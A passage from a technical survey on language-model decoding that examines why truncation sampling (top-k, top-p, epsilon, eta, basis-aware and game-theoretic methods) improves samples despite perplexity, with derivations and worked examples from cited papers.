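An older argument applies to generative models of every kind. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, consider a model that produces a sample from an excellent distribution $p$ only 1% of the time and otherwise outputs noise from $q$:

$$\log\left[0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)\right]\ge\log p(x)-\log 100$$

The model loses at most $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats, of log-likelihood on the whole sample, although 99% of its output is noise. For a text of 1,000 tokens, this loss would raise perplexity by less than 0.5%. The researchers, who worked mainly with images and credit the argument to van den Oord and Dambre, note that two models can differ by thousands of nats even on images of 32 by 32 pixels.

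If a share $s$ of a model's texts is clean and follows the true distribution, the model's expected log loss exceeds that of the true distribution by at most $-\log s$ per text. Perplexity is computed from the average loss per token, so for texts of $T$ tokens the increase in that average is at most $(-\log s)/T$. When each token has a 0.001 chance of being garbage, 37% of 1,000-token texts are clean and the bound is 1 nat per text. When only 1% are clean, the bound is 4.6 nats per text.

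The noisy model of Theis and colleagues would do better with a prompt, though. They show that it can still fill in missing pixels or classify an image well, because the part of the image it is given is far more probable under $p$ than under $q$. Similarly, a human-written opening would make it clear that the text comes from $p$, so the continuation would almost always be good. A prompt doesn't give this protection to a model that has a separate chance of producing garbage at each token, so that model is the closer analogy for the prompted passages that readers rated.

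A model can also produce good samples while having poor likelihood. Theis and colleagues describe a lookup table that outputs stored training images. Its samples look convincing, but it gives unseen images very low probability. Similarly, a program that only reproduces its training documents would write fluent text but have infinite perplexity on any new text.

A sufficiently small loss on whole texts does guarantee good samples. Kang and Hashimoto cite Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance (TV):

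$$\mathrm{TV}(P^*,Q)^2\le\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,Q)$$

This inequality guarantees that a model misplaces no more than 5% of the probability over 1,000-token texts only if the divergence is at most 0.005 nats per text, or 0.000005 per token. A perplexity of 12.38 would have to be within about 0.00006 of its ideal value. Published perplexities are not nearly that precise, and nobody knows the ideal value for human text. Chen and colleagues also prove that, even for a simple family of models, the divergence over whole sequences can grow in proportion to their length.

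### Covering and mode-seeking

The direction of the KL divergence determines which error counts most. The forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P^*\|Q)$, averages over human text and becomes large when the model gives very low probability to text that people write. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P^*)$, averages over the model's own output and becomes large when the model produces text that people would not write. Researchers call the forward direction covering and the reverse direction mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of a distribution.

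Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, explains the terms using a true distribution with several peaks and a model that can have only one. For example, a model might fit one normal curve to an equal mix of two, centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The forward divergence is lowest for a wide curve centred between the peaks, while the reverse divergence is lowest for a curve that sits close to one peak and barely covers the other.

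| Fitted curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 0, standard deviation 3.16 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Centre 3, standard deviation 1 | 8.3 | 0.69 |

The wide curve puts 25% of its probability between −1 and 1, where the true distribution has only 2%. The narrow curve produces only plausible values but misses half of the possibilities.

Huszár argued that the reverse divergence is closer to how people judge samples. A reader sees only what the model wrote and compares it with what they would expect to read. Maximum-likelihood training minimises the forward divergence, which would explain why models trained this way sometimes produce text unlike anything in their data. The reverse divergence is impractical to train on because computing it requires the true probability of the text the model generates, and developers have only samples of human text.

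The choice between the two divergences matters only when the model is imperfect. Both are zero when the model matches the true distribution, so a flexible enough model trained on unlimited data would reach the same solution under either.

### What the argument does not establish

If a model's distribution were the true one, no alteration could lower its expected loss. This follows from the inequality $\log t\le t-1$, with the sums running over tokens that $P^*$ allows:

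$$\sum_v P^*(v)\log\frac{Q(v)}{P^*(v)}\le\sum_v P^*(v)\left(\frac{Q(v)}{P^*(v)}-1\right)\le 0$$

The left-hand side is minus the KL divergence, so no $Q$ has a lower cross-entropy than $P^*$. The case for truncation therefore depends on real models having errors in the tail.

A model with low perplexity can still have a bad tail, but low perplexity is not evidence of one. Holtzman and colleagues wrote that the tail contains tens of thousands of tokens that are "over-represented in the aggregate". Only measurements of actual models can settle that claim. It does not follow from hedging, since in the example of the 100 contexts the word appeared in the wrong places but no more often than it should.

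Holtzman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 12.38 for human text and 22.73 for ancestral samples, which allows a rough estimate of how much garbage would be needed to produce the gap. If GPT-2 Large were a mixture of the true distribution and garbage spread evenly over its 50,257 tokens, a garbage share of 0.1% would raise the perplexity of its samples only to about 12.6. Reaching 22.73 would take a share of about 5%, or one token in 20, which would still raise held-out perplexity by less than 6%. The real tail is probably not so simple, and a first mistake may also lead the model to make more, in which case a smaller share would be enough.

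Truncation works only if the misplaced probability lies mostly on tokens that the model gives low probability, and the asymmetry does not guarantee this. In the example with two peaks, the wide curve is highest at 0, where true values are rare, so trimming its tails would keep the worst part. Kang and Hashimoto make this point about a similar example, in which even the model's most likely output is improbable under the true distribution.

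Finlayson and colleagues prove that if a model never underestimates the logarithm of any token's true probability by more than $\delta$, a threshold of $1-e^{-\delta}$ removes every impossible token. Because probabilities sum to one, the model can overestimate one token only by underestimating others, so it cannot overestimate any token's probability by more than that threshold. But the guarantee is too weak to justify the settings people use. It covers a threshold of 0.0009, a typical value in epsilon sampling, only if the model underestimates no token's probability by more than about 0.09%. If the model underestimated some by 10%, the threshold would have to be 0.1, which would remove many good words.

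Text can also match the distribution without being good. Finlayson and colleagues note that the meaning of a language's "true" distribution is not entirely clear, and they use the distribution behind internet text as a substitute. Such data include errors. Kang and Hashimoto checked 300 headlines from a standard dataset for training summarisation systems and found that 35% contained facts that did not follow from the article. A model that matched this distribution perfectly would produce such headlines just as often, and readers might prefer an altered version of it.

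### Ranking models and ranking samplers

Perplexity is still a good guide to which of two models is better. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) reported a strong correlation between chatbots' perplexity and human ratings of their replies. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks and found a correlation of about −0.95 between their average scores and their cross-entropy per character. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), a single curve related held-out loss to benchmark results for models of several sizes trained with different strategies for stretching limited data.

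In many contexts, a better model gives more probability to the words people wrote, and these gains can easily outweigh a 0.1% penalty for giving probability to bad words. Models trained on the same objective may also have similar tails, which would leave their ranking unchanged. In one experiment, image models with better likelihoods were also better at fooling people. Theis and colleagues similarly warned that this correlation might vanish for models trained in other ways, because all the models in the experiment had been trained to minimise the same divergence.

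Many benchmarks also never sample from the tail. For mathematics and programming problems, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* measured the probability the model assigned to the reference answer, which is close to measuring perplexity. A model with a bad tail could do well on such a test and still write incoherent stories.

Comparing samplers is a different problem, because they all start from the same model and differ only in how they reshape its probabilities. Removing all the garbage can lower the loss by at most $-\log(1-e)$, while removing one token that later appears in the test text makes it infinite. Even a small floor under the probabilities does not reverse the result. Martins and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on Wikipedia articles and computed their smoothed perplexity for several rules:

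| Rule | Average number of tokens kept | Smoothed perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 50,257 | 13.29 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 562 | 15.51 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 50 | 21.90 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 512.50 |

The fewer tokens a rule kept, the worse its score. The same paper also used a score bounded between 0 and 1, so that no single token can dominate it. On that measure, nucleus sampling scored slightly higher than no truncation, 0.686 to 0.683.

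Perplexity is also an imperfect way to rank models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) states that loss corresponds to ability only when the training data stay the same. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that models with similar losses sometimes performed differently after further training on reasoning tasks, and that the model with the lower loss was occasionally worse.

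Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that averaging can hide errors even when a model always picks its most likely token. They study models that copy strings of zeros and ones. If a transformer of a common type copies some arbitrarily long string with near certainty, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly while its average loss on them approaches zero. For example, the model may get only the last digit wrong in a string of zeros ending in a one. The longer the string, the less the loss on that digit adds to the average.

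They also show that a less accurate model can have better perplexity than a more accurate one if the more accurate one is overconfident. For example, a model that answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly but always gives its answer a probability of 99% has an average loss of 0.47. A model that answers 85% correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 85% has an average loss of 0.42, and therefore better perplexity. Truncation makes a model overconfident in a similar way.

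## Theories of where the tail's errors come from

*Decoding Game* (2024) describes theoretical explanations for decoding methods as very sparse. Two accounts do address why a model's misplaced probability would lie mostly in the tail, as truncation requires. Hewitt and colleagues treat the model as a smoothed version of the true distribution. Finlayson and colleagues derive an upper bound on the probability a model can give to a token that should have none. In both accounts, a bad token is one with a true probability of zero, and truncation is an attempt to recover the support of the true distribution.

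### The model as a smoothed distribution

Smoothing is older than neural networks. Early language models counted how often each word followed the few words before it. Most combinations never occur in a given corpus, so the raw counts gave most words a probability of zero, and developers mixed in a little probability for every word to keep perplexity finite. Hewitt and colleagues propose that training leaves neural models with a similar mixture. In each context, they write the model's distribution as

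$$P(v)=\lambda P^*(v)+(1-\lambda)\,U(v)$$

Here $U$ is a smoothing distribution and $\lambda$ is the weight on the true one. The garbage mixture discussed earlier had the same form, but this model adds two restrictions. $U$ must be nearly uniform, with every token's probability within a fraction $\gamma$ of $1/|V|$, and $\lambda$ must always be at least some constant $\lambda_{\min}$, such as 0.8. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the smoothing may come from training on each text only once. Every training step then uses new text, so the model has to leave some probability for unexpected tokens.

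A truncation rule can go wrong in two ways under this model. With $S$ for the true support and $A$ for the kept set, Hewitt and colleagues define the error as

$$\beta_{\text{var}}\sum_{v\in S,\;v\notin A}P^*(v)\;+\;\beta_{\text{sup}}\sum_{v\in A,\;v\notin S}P_{\text{trunc}}(v)$$

The first sum is the probability of the valid tokens that the rule cut, and the second is the chance of drawing an invalid token. The weights set how much each error matters for the task. Suppose the last two tokens of the seven-token toy distribution are invalid and the model gives the other five the right relative probabilities. Ancestral sampling then draws an invalid token 3% of the time and cuts no valid tokens. Top-p with $p=0.9$ never draws an invalid token but cuts a valid one that people choose 4.1% of the time. Ancestral sampling is better with equal weights, but top-p is better if invalid tokens count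 double.

### Two principles for truncation

In the mixture, an invalid token gets all its probability from the smoothing distribution, so its probability can be at most

$$\frac{(1-\lambda_{\min})(1+\gamma)}{|V|}$$

Any token above this limit must be valid, so Hewitt and colleagues conclude that a truncation rule should never cut a high-probability word. They call this the absolute probability principle. Top-p violates it, as the earlier "Donald" example showed. When Finlayson and colleagues reran that example, top-p again kept only "Trump", although GPT-2 gave "Glover" a probability of 0.62%, more than 300 times its probability under a uniform distribution. After "My name", top-p kept "is" and cut "'s", which had a probability of 3.2%.

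The relative probability principle applies to contexts in which every word is improbable. There a rule should cut only words that are improbable compared with the rest. This principle rests on a further assumption, that contexts with high entropy have less smoothing, which limits the probability of an invalid token to

$$\alpha\,e^{-H}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant and $H$ is the entropy of the true distribution. The factor $e^{-H}$ is the probability of each word in a uniform distribution with that entropy. Epsilon sampling breaks this principle, because its fixed floor would have to be impractically low to keep the more than ten thousand words that top-p allows with GPT-2 after "The" at the start of a document.

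Both limits hold at once, so a token that exceeds the smaller one must be valid. The best threshold under the smoothing model is therefore

$$\eta^*=\min\!\left(\frac{(1-\lambda_{\min})(1+\gamma)}{|V|},\;\alpha\,e^{-H}\right)$$

This threshold lets no invalid token through, and any lower one might, but it also cuts valid tokens that fall below it. Eta sampling has the same form, but it replaces the unknown first term with a setting $\epsilon$, uses $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ for $\alpha$, and uses the entropy of the model's distribution instead of the true one. At $\epsilon=0.0009$, the second term sets the threshold when the entropy exceeds 3.5, the entropy of about 33 equally likely words.

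The thresholds that work best in practice are far higher than this theory implies. With $\lambda_{\min}=0.8$, exactly uniform smoothing and GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the first limit is 0.000004. When Hewitt and colleagues searched for the settings with the highest MAUVE scores across four sizes of GPT-2, the best values for epsilon and eta sampling were between 0.0003 and 0.002. Assuming more smoothing would not close the gap, since even a completely uniform distribution would give each token only 0.00002. Either the invalid probability is concentrated on particular tokens, or the best-scoring thresholds also cut many valid words. Hewitt and colleagues allow for the second possibility when they note that the threshold that exactly excludes invalid words may not be the best one for a given task.

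There is also some sign of the first. One of Hewitt and colleagues' prompts lists the capitals of several countries correctly and then asks for the capital of Ghana. When Finlayson and colleagues reran it, GPT-2 gave "Acc", the start of "Accra", a probability of 0.99 and "Ab" a probability of 0.0068. The probability of "Ab" is about 340 times the uniform level, so "Ab" counts as valid under the smoothing model. A neural network's mistakes tend to resemble right answers, whereas uniform smoothing would produce arbitrary words. On this prompt, top-p allowed only the correct capital while eta sampling allowed others, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that top-p may be better for answering questions.

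Following the two principles also made little difference to MAUVE. With GPT-2 Large, top-p scored 0.932, eta sampling 0.935 and epsilon sampling 0.936, while ancestral sampling scored 0.845. Nearly all of the gain over ancestral sampling came from truncating, whichever method was used. The direct illustration of the theory is a count-based model that wrote nonsense after uniform smoothing led it to an unseen word.

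### Whether flat distributions have less smoothing

Hewitt and colleagues call the idea that high-entropy distributions are better estimated "probably the most tenuous assumption" in their model. They defend it by arguing that the contexts with the most possible continuations, such as a document that begins with "The", are also very common, so the language model has seen plenty of examples.

Later experiments are evidence against the smoothing account. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, trained small transformers on artificial text in which each word depends only on the two before it. They generated the text from word frequencies in a collection of simple stories, so they knew the true distribution exactly. The models consistently put some probability on words that could not come next, as the smoothing account predicts. But among contexts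 that were equally common in training, they put more probability on such words when more words could come next, whereas the account requires them to put less.

Zucchet and colleagues also analyse a simplified model that explains the pattern. Suppose a context has $k$ equally likely valid tokens out of a vocabulary of $|V|$. Each valid token then appears in only one of every $k$ examples, so training strengthens it slowly. After a long training time $t$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, which is almost equal to the leaked probability, is about

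$$\frac{k\,(|V|-k)}{t\,|V|}$$

The invalid tokens share this leak equally, as in the smoothing that Hewitt and colleagues assumed, so each gets about $k/(t|V|)$. Doubling the number of valid tokens, $k$, therefore doubles the probability of every invalid token but halves the limit $\alpha e^{-H}$, which here equals $\alpha/k$.

These comparisons hold the frequency of the context fixed, so they do not by themselves refute the defence that high-entropy contexts are common. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) tested very common contexts in real text. It compared the predictions of the Pythia models, a family of public base models, with how often each token had followed the same context in their training data. Among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the total variation distance between model and data rose with the entropy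 of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.81 for the largest model (12 billion parameters). One such context, a line of code that declares a string variable and stops just before its name, occurred 14,151 times. Almost any name could follow, and the distance was 0.79 out of a possible 1.

Total variation also counts errors among valid tokens, so Izzo's result does not measure smoothing alone. But it shows that thousands of examples are not enough for a model to learn a flat distribution well. The effect was weaker for longer contexts.

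Eta sampling can be sensible even if the assumption behind it is wrong. When the next-word distribution is flat, each good word has a low probability, so the probability cutoff has to drop to keep those words, whether or not bad words also become rarer.

### A limit on overestimation

Finlayson and colleagues make no assumption about how the misplaced probability is distributed. Their guarantee, introduced earlier, assumes only that the model never understates the logarithm of a true probability by more than $\delta$, which means that for every token

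$$P(v)\ge e^{-\delta}P^*(v)$$

They start from underestimates because overestimates have no limit on a logarithmic scale. If a token's true probability is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, so any positive estimate is infinitely too high on that scale.

Because both distributions sum to one, it follows that for any token $v$

$$P(v)-P^*(v)=\sum_{u\ne v}\left(P^*(u)-P(u)\right)\le\left(1-e^{-\delta}\right)\sum_{u\ne v}P^*(u)\le 1-e^{-\delta}$$

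The first inequality applies the assumption to each of the other tokens, and the second holds because their true probabilities sum to at most one. If $v$ is invalid, $P^*(v)$ is zero, so the model's probability for it cannot exceed the threshold of $1-e^{-\delta}$.

The guarantee needs either an extremely accurate model or a very high threshold:

| Largest ratio of true to model probability | Threshold needed |
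|---|---|
| 1.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 1.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 1.004 | 0.004 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 |
| 1.9 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.90 |

The first three thresholds are typical of those in use. A model that met the condition for 0.0009 would have a perplexity within 0.09% of the lowest possible value, because the divergence is an average of $\log(P^*/P)$ and no term exceeds $\delta$. Each larger version of GPT-2 had a perplexity far more than 0.09% below that of the previous version, so at least the smaller versions fail the condition.

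One of Finlayson and colleagues' examples allows a ratio of 1.9, which requires a threshold of 0.47. That threshold can never keep more than two tokens, and it keeps none when the most likely token has a probability below 0.47. They also derive a general upper limit on $\delta$, equal to the negative logarithm of the smallest probability the model assigns, but it is too large to help in practice. For a model that assigns equal probability to every token in GPT-2's vocabulary, the limit is 10.8, which gives a threshold of 0.99998.

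The theorem is weak because it covers the worst case, in which all the misplaced probability goes to a single invalid token. The smoothing account assumes the opposite extreme, an even spread over the whole vocabulary. A mixture with $\lambda=0.8$ understates valid tokens by up to 20%, so the theorem requires a threshold of 0.2, while under the smoothing account the threshold is only 0.000004. Real models probably lie between the two. If a model gave 5% of its probability to invalid tokens and spread it evenly over 56 or more of them, a threshold of 0.0009 would remove it all. Truncation with a low threshold depends on the misplaced probability being spread over many tokens, which neither account establishes.

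### The softmax bottleneck

The softmax bottleneck is one possible reason a model would understate some probabilities. A language model summarises the context in a list of numbers called the hidden state, which its output layer multiplies by a fixed matrix $W$ to get one logit per token. In GPT-2 XL the hidden state has 1,600 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The model cannot adjust 50,257 logits independently with 1,600 numbers, so raising one token's logit also raises the logits of tokens with similar rows in $W$.

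*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) gave this limit a precise form. Put the true log-probabilities for many contexts into a matrix $M$, with a row for each context and a column for each token. The rank of $M$ is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows. If the hidden state has $d$ numbers and

$$d<\operatorname{rank}(M)-1$$

then there is at least one context in which the model's distribution must be wrong, whatever its parameters. The paper hypothesised that natural language has a high enough rank for this to matter.

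Finlayson and colleagues use $W$ itself to work out which errors the bottleneck could have caused. When a model has reached the lowest cross-entropy possible for a context, a small change in the hidden state $h$ no longer reduces the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is $P-P^*$, so the gradient with respect to $h$ is $W^\top(P-P^*)$. Setting it to zero gives

$$W^\top P^*=W^\top P$$

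The true distribution must satisfy these equations, although many other distributions do too. If every distribution that satisfies them gives a token a nonzero probability, that token must be valid. Finlayson and colleagues combine this test with the earlier assumption that no true probability exceeds $e^{\delta}$ times the model's. Their method, basis-aware threshold sampling, draws a token from the model and rejects it if some distribution meets both conditions and gives the token zero probability.

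The paper's smallest example has three tokens and a hidden state of one number, 2.55. The matrix $W$ contains 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29, so the model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. In this example, each token's true probability can be up to 1.9 times the model's.

- The first token could be invalid. The distribution (0, 0.70, 0.30) meets both conditions, because 0.55 lies between 0.71 and 0.29 and a mixture of the other two tokens looks the same to the output layer.
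- The second token must be valid. Without it, the weighted average of $W$ could not exceed 0.55, and the model's average is 0.585.
- The third token must also be valid. Without it, the first token would need a probability of 0.78, more than 1.9 times 0.33.

The method therefore rejects a token with a probability of 0.33 and keeps one with 0.17, which no threshold can do. An ordinary threshold with the same allowance, 0.47, would keep only the second token.

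In a more natural example, GPT-2 predicts what follows "Taylor" and gives the fragment "Sw" a slightly higher probability than "Hanson", apparently because the row for "Sw" in $W$ resembles the row for "Swift", the most likely continuation. Basis-aware sampling rejects "Sw" and keeps "Hanson".

The full test takes more than a minute for each token it checks, even with commercial software. Finlayson and colleagues reduced the hundreds of equations to about 20, which cut the time to roughly a tenth of a second per generated token. They compared the method with eta sampling at settings that reject the same share of human text. At strict settings, close to greedy decoding, it raised MAUVE by 1.8 to 2.8 points out of 100 on all four sizes of GPT-2. At each rule's best settings, no method was consistently best.

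Readers' preferences were even weaker. Finlayson and colleagues found that readers preferred basis-aware sampling to eta sampling by 43% to 38%, with the rest undecided, and by 48% to 47% at a much stricter setting. But adding equations back into the test raised MAUVE for GPT-2 XL, which is better evidence that the information in $W$ is useful.

### How much the bottleneck explains

Finlayson and colleagues suggest that developers have had little reason to remove the bottleneck because truncation already corrects most of the errors it causes. As evidence, they show that truncation raises the rank of GPT-2 XL's log-probabilities from at most about 1,600 to a much higher value. But almost any token-by-token change to the probabilities, even a harmful one, would raise the rank, so the higher rank does not show that truncation moves the model closer to the true distribution.

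Izzo tested the bottleneck more directly by looking for the best predictions it allows. The test fitted the next-token frequencies after about 84,000 contexts, using freely chosen hidden states of 2,560 numbers, the size used in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The fit was far closer than that of any trained model, including larger ones, so the trained models smoothed the data much more than the bottleneck required. Fitting 84,000 contexts is easier than fitting a whole training corpus, and Izzo leaves open whether the result would hold for many more contexts.

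If it does, basis-aware sampling has a problem, because its equations hold only when the hidden state for each context is the best possible one, and the trained models were apparently far from that. A network also computes the hidden states for all contexts with the same parameters, so improving the hidden state for one context can make another's worse.

Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, prove that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of the most likely tokens. They question whether the bottleneck limits language models much. Their result is compatible with ordinary truncation, since the errors the bottleneck forces on a model could still fall in the tail. It is less favourable to basis-aware sampling, whose distinctive advantage is being able to reject a token that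 ranks above good ones.

The bottleneck may do more harm during training. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, point out that the signal for correcting the logits must pass back through the same narrow layer to reach the rest of the network. In several families of models, the signal lost 95 to 99% of its size on the way. They also trained models that differed only in the width of this layer, and the widest reached the narrowest one's final loss with about a sixteenth of the training text.

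In another experiment, Godey and Artzi used an artificial language in which every text repeats a single symbol. A hidden state of two numbers is enough to represent this language, but when it had 131,072 symbols, a model with a hidden state of 576 numbers failed to learn it at any learning rate they tried, and its output switched between symbols. The width of the output layer can thus cause a model to generate wrong tokens even when the model is able to represent the correct output. Neither basis-aware sampling nor a threshold is designed to identify such errors.

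### Whether any word is impossible

Both accounts depend on some words having a true probability of exactly zero. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of "ate" after "I went to the", but a typing error or a grammar lesson quoting the mistake could produce that sequence. If every word has some chance of appearing, the true support is the whole vocabulary, and truncation could only do harm by Hewitt and colleagues' measure of error.

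Data cannot show which words are impossible, because most contexts are too rare. One context that Izzo examined, "there are some pretty serious challenges, like", occurred once in the training data. Based on frequency, the word that followed has a probability of 1 and every other word has a probability of zero, although many others would be fine. *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* (2024) nevertheless estimates the set of possible next tokens from data, by recording which tokens follow each opening in a body of text, and evaluates truncation rules by how well they cover that set. The estimate is useful for comparing rules but omits valid words. The paper also sets aside bad tokens that rank above good ones, since truncation cannot remove them, and argues that most bad tokens are in the tail.

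The theories still work if bad words are merely very rare. The proof of the overestimation limit also shows that

$$P^*(v)\ge P(v)-\left(1-e^{-\delta}\right)$$

so a token that exceeds the threshold by 0.01 has a true probability of at least 0.01. In the smoothing model, the ratio of the model's probability to the true one is

$$\frac{P(v)}{P^*(v)}=\lambda+(1-\lambda)\frac{U(v)}{P^*(v)}$$

which grows as the true probability shrinks. With $\lambda=0.8$ and GPT-2's vocabulary, the model would use a word with a true probability of 0.1 about 20% too rarely, and one with a true probability of one in a million almost five times too often. Truncation would then remove the words that the model overuses most, even though people do sometimes write them.

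The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, makes some token sequences impossible. If it always turns "the" into a single token, it never produces "th" followed by "e" for that word. The softmax still gives such sequences some probability. *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (2024) and *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) prove that setting the probabilities of these invalid tokens to zero and rescaling the rest always brings a model closer to the true distribution. This kind of truncation therefore improves held-out perplexity, though only slightly, because the models already gave the invalid tokens much lower probabilities than the valid ones.

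## Truncation as the solution to a different optimisation problem

The smoothing account and the limit on overestimation both treat truncation as a repair to the model's probabilities. Other theories treat generating text as a different task from predicting it, one for which truncation may be the best method. Each states an objective for generation and derives truncation from it. How much this explains depends on whether there is a reason to want the objective other than that it leads to truncation.

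### A game against the true distribution

*Decoding Game* describes a contest between two players. Strategist knows the model's distribution $P$ and picks a distribution $Q$ from which to draw the next token. Nature sees $Q$ and then picks the true distribution $P^*$ that makes Strategist's token look worst, but must stay within a total variation distance $\epsilon$ of the model. The payoff to Strategist is the average log-probability of the token under the true distribution:

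$$\max_{Q}\;\min_{\mathrm{TV}(P^*,P)\le\epsilon}\;\sum_v Q(v)\log P^*(v)$$

This payoff is the negative of a reverse cross-entropy, so the penalty is infinite for producing words that people never write, but not for forbidding words that they do.

If $\epsilon$ is zero, Strategist should always pick the most probable token. Otherwise Nature can reduce the probability of any token to zero if the model gives it $\epsilon$ or less, so Strategist must truncate the distribution and never draw those tokens. Strategist randomises among the remaining tokens because Nature can take $\epsilon$ away from any one of them, which makes it risky to rely on a single token.

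Suppose the model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. Nature can reduce the probability of either of the last two to zero. If Strategist always plays the first token, Nature lowers its probability to 0.35 and the payoff is $\log 0.35$, or −1.05. If Strategist plays the first two tokens with probabilities of 0.534 and 0.466, the payoff is −0.99 whichever of them Nature lowers. Ordinary rescaling would give almost the same probabilities, 0.529 and 0.471. *Decoding Game* proves that, in general, the best strategy cuts the tail, and that truncating and rescaling is a first-order approximation to that strategy.

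The theorem also determines how many tokens to keep, but this part fits practice badly. By its exact formula, Strategist keeps a second token only if $\epsilon$ is at least the gap between the top two probabilities and smaller than the second probability. No value of $\epsilon$ satisfies both conditions when the top token is at least twice as probable as the next. In the seven-token toy distribution, it is exactly twice as probable, so the formula gives greedy decoding at every $\epsilon$.

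*Decoding Game* relaxed the restrictions on $\epsilon$ in its experiments and got its best results at 0.95 and 0.99. At such values Nature could eliminate every token in most contexts, so the original game would have no finite payoff. The best versions also flattened the probabilities of the kept tokens with a temperature between 1.5 and 2.5. On the toy distribution, the setting that worked best for GPT-2 Small keeps three tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.46, 0.32 and 0.22, whereas rescaling would give 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. The sampler was about as good as nucleus sampling, with MAUVE scores of 0.926 against 0.923 for GPT-2 Small and 0.947 against 0.954 for GPT-2 Large. These scores support the sampler but are little evidence about the theorem, because the sampler breaks the theorem's assumptions.

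Rescaling also depends on using the logarithm in the payoff. If the payoff uses another increasing function $f$ of the true probability, the weight of each kept token becomes roughly proportional to $1/f'(P(v))$, which equals $P(v)$ only when $f$ is the logarithm. A different family of functions yields temperature scaling instead.

The game adds to the earlier accounts because it doesn't require the model to overestimate the tail, only that its probabilities might be wrong by some amount in an unknown direction. A small error can account for all of a rare token's probability but only a little of a common token's, so a sampler that guards against such errors avoids rare tokens. The game's weak point is the adversary, because there is no reason to expect training errors to work against whatever the sampler chooses. The payoff also doesn't reward variety.

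### A charge for every token kept

Noarov, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models*, look for the distribution that stays closest to the model's while paying a fixed charge $\lambda$ for each token it keeps:

$$\min_Q\; D(Q,P)+\lambda\,|\text{support of }Q|$$

When $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, the solution takes two steps. For a given kept set with retained mass $Z$, the closest distribution is the rescaled one, and its divergence from the model is $-\log Z$. The problem then reduces to minimising

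$$-\log Z+\lambda k$$

where $k$ is the number of tokens kept. For any $k$, the most probable tokens give the largest $Z$, so the answer is top-k sampling with ordinary rescaling. On the toy distribution with $\lambda=0.1$, the total cost is 0.79 for one token, 0.49 for two, 0.44 for three and 0.47 for four, so the rule keeps three.

The direction of the divergence matters. With the arguments swapped, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is infinite after any cut, and no charge could justify truncation.

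With a fixed penalty $\lambda$ per token, $k$ changes with the context. The next most probable token is kept only if its probability exceeds $e^\lambda-1$ times the mass already kept, or about 10.5% of that mass for $\lambda=0.1$. After "Donald", the rule keeps only "Trump", which has a probability of 0.96. In a context with ten thousand equally likely words, it keeps ten. The theory therefore does not justify the fixed $k$ of ordinary top-k sampling. Its condition looks more like that of min-p, although Noarov and colleagues leave min-p and top-p to future work.

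They prove the result for many Bregman divergences, a family that measures the gap between a convex function and its tangent and includes both KL divergence and squared error. Keeping the most probable tokens is optimal across a broad class of them, and a quick search finds the best $k$. But each divergence redistributes the missing probability differently. For the three leading tokens of the toy distribution, which have probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.12, some of the possibilities are:

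| Divergence | How it fills the missing 0.13 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KL | In proportion to each probability | 0.575, 0.287, 0.138 |
| Squared error | In equal shares | 0.543, 0.293, 0.163 |
| One extreme of the family | All to the leading token | 0.63, 0.25, 0.12 |
| The other extreme | To the smallest first | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |

On grade-school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B was about as accurate with the squared-error version as with ordinary top-k at moderate temperatures. At a temperature of 1.5, the squared-error version was more accurate, scoring 65.0% against 58.5% at one setting. So there is no special reason to prefer ordinary rescaling in practice either.

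The theory assumes that a short list of tokens is desirable. Nothing we know about language or readers justifies a penalty of 0.1 for each additional token. Noarov and colleagues appeal to the intuition that true next-token distributions are sparse and the model's tail is noisy, but anyone defending truncation needs to establish that claim.

### One template for many rules

Ji and colleagues, whose derivation of the softmax appeared earlier, fit most decoding rules into a single problem:

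$$\max_{Q\in C}\;\sum_v Q(v)\,z_v-\lambda\,\Omega(Q)$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, $\Omega$ is a penalty on the shape of the distribution, and $C$ is the set of allowed distributions. The solution is greedy decoding if there is no penalty, and the softmax at temperature $\lambda$ if the penalty is negative entropy.

Ji and colleagues obtain top-k and top-p by writing the kept set into $C$ by hand, so the optimisation determines only the probabilities within that set.

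A different penalty can produce a cut by itself. If $\Omega$ is half the sum of the squared probabilities, the solution is a rule called sparsemax:

$$Q(v)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\max(0,\;z_v-\eta)$$

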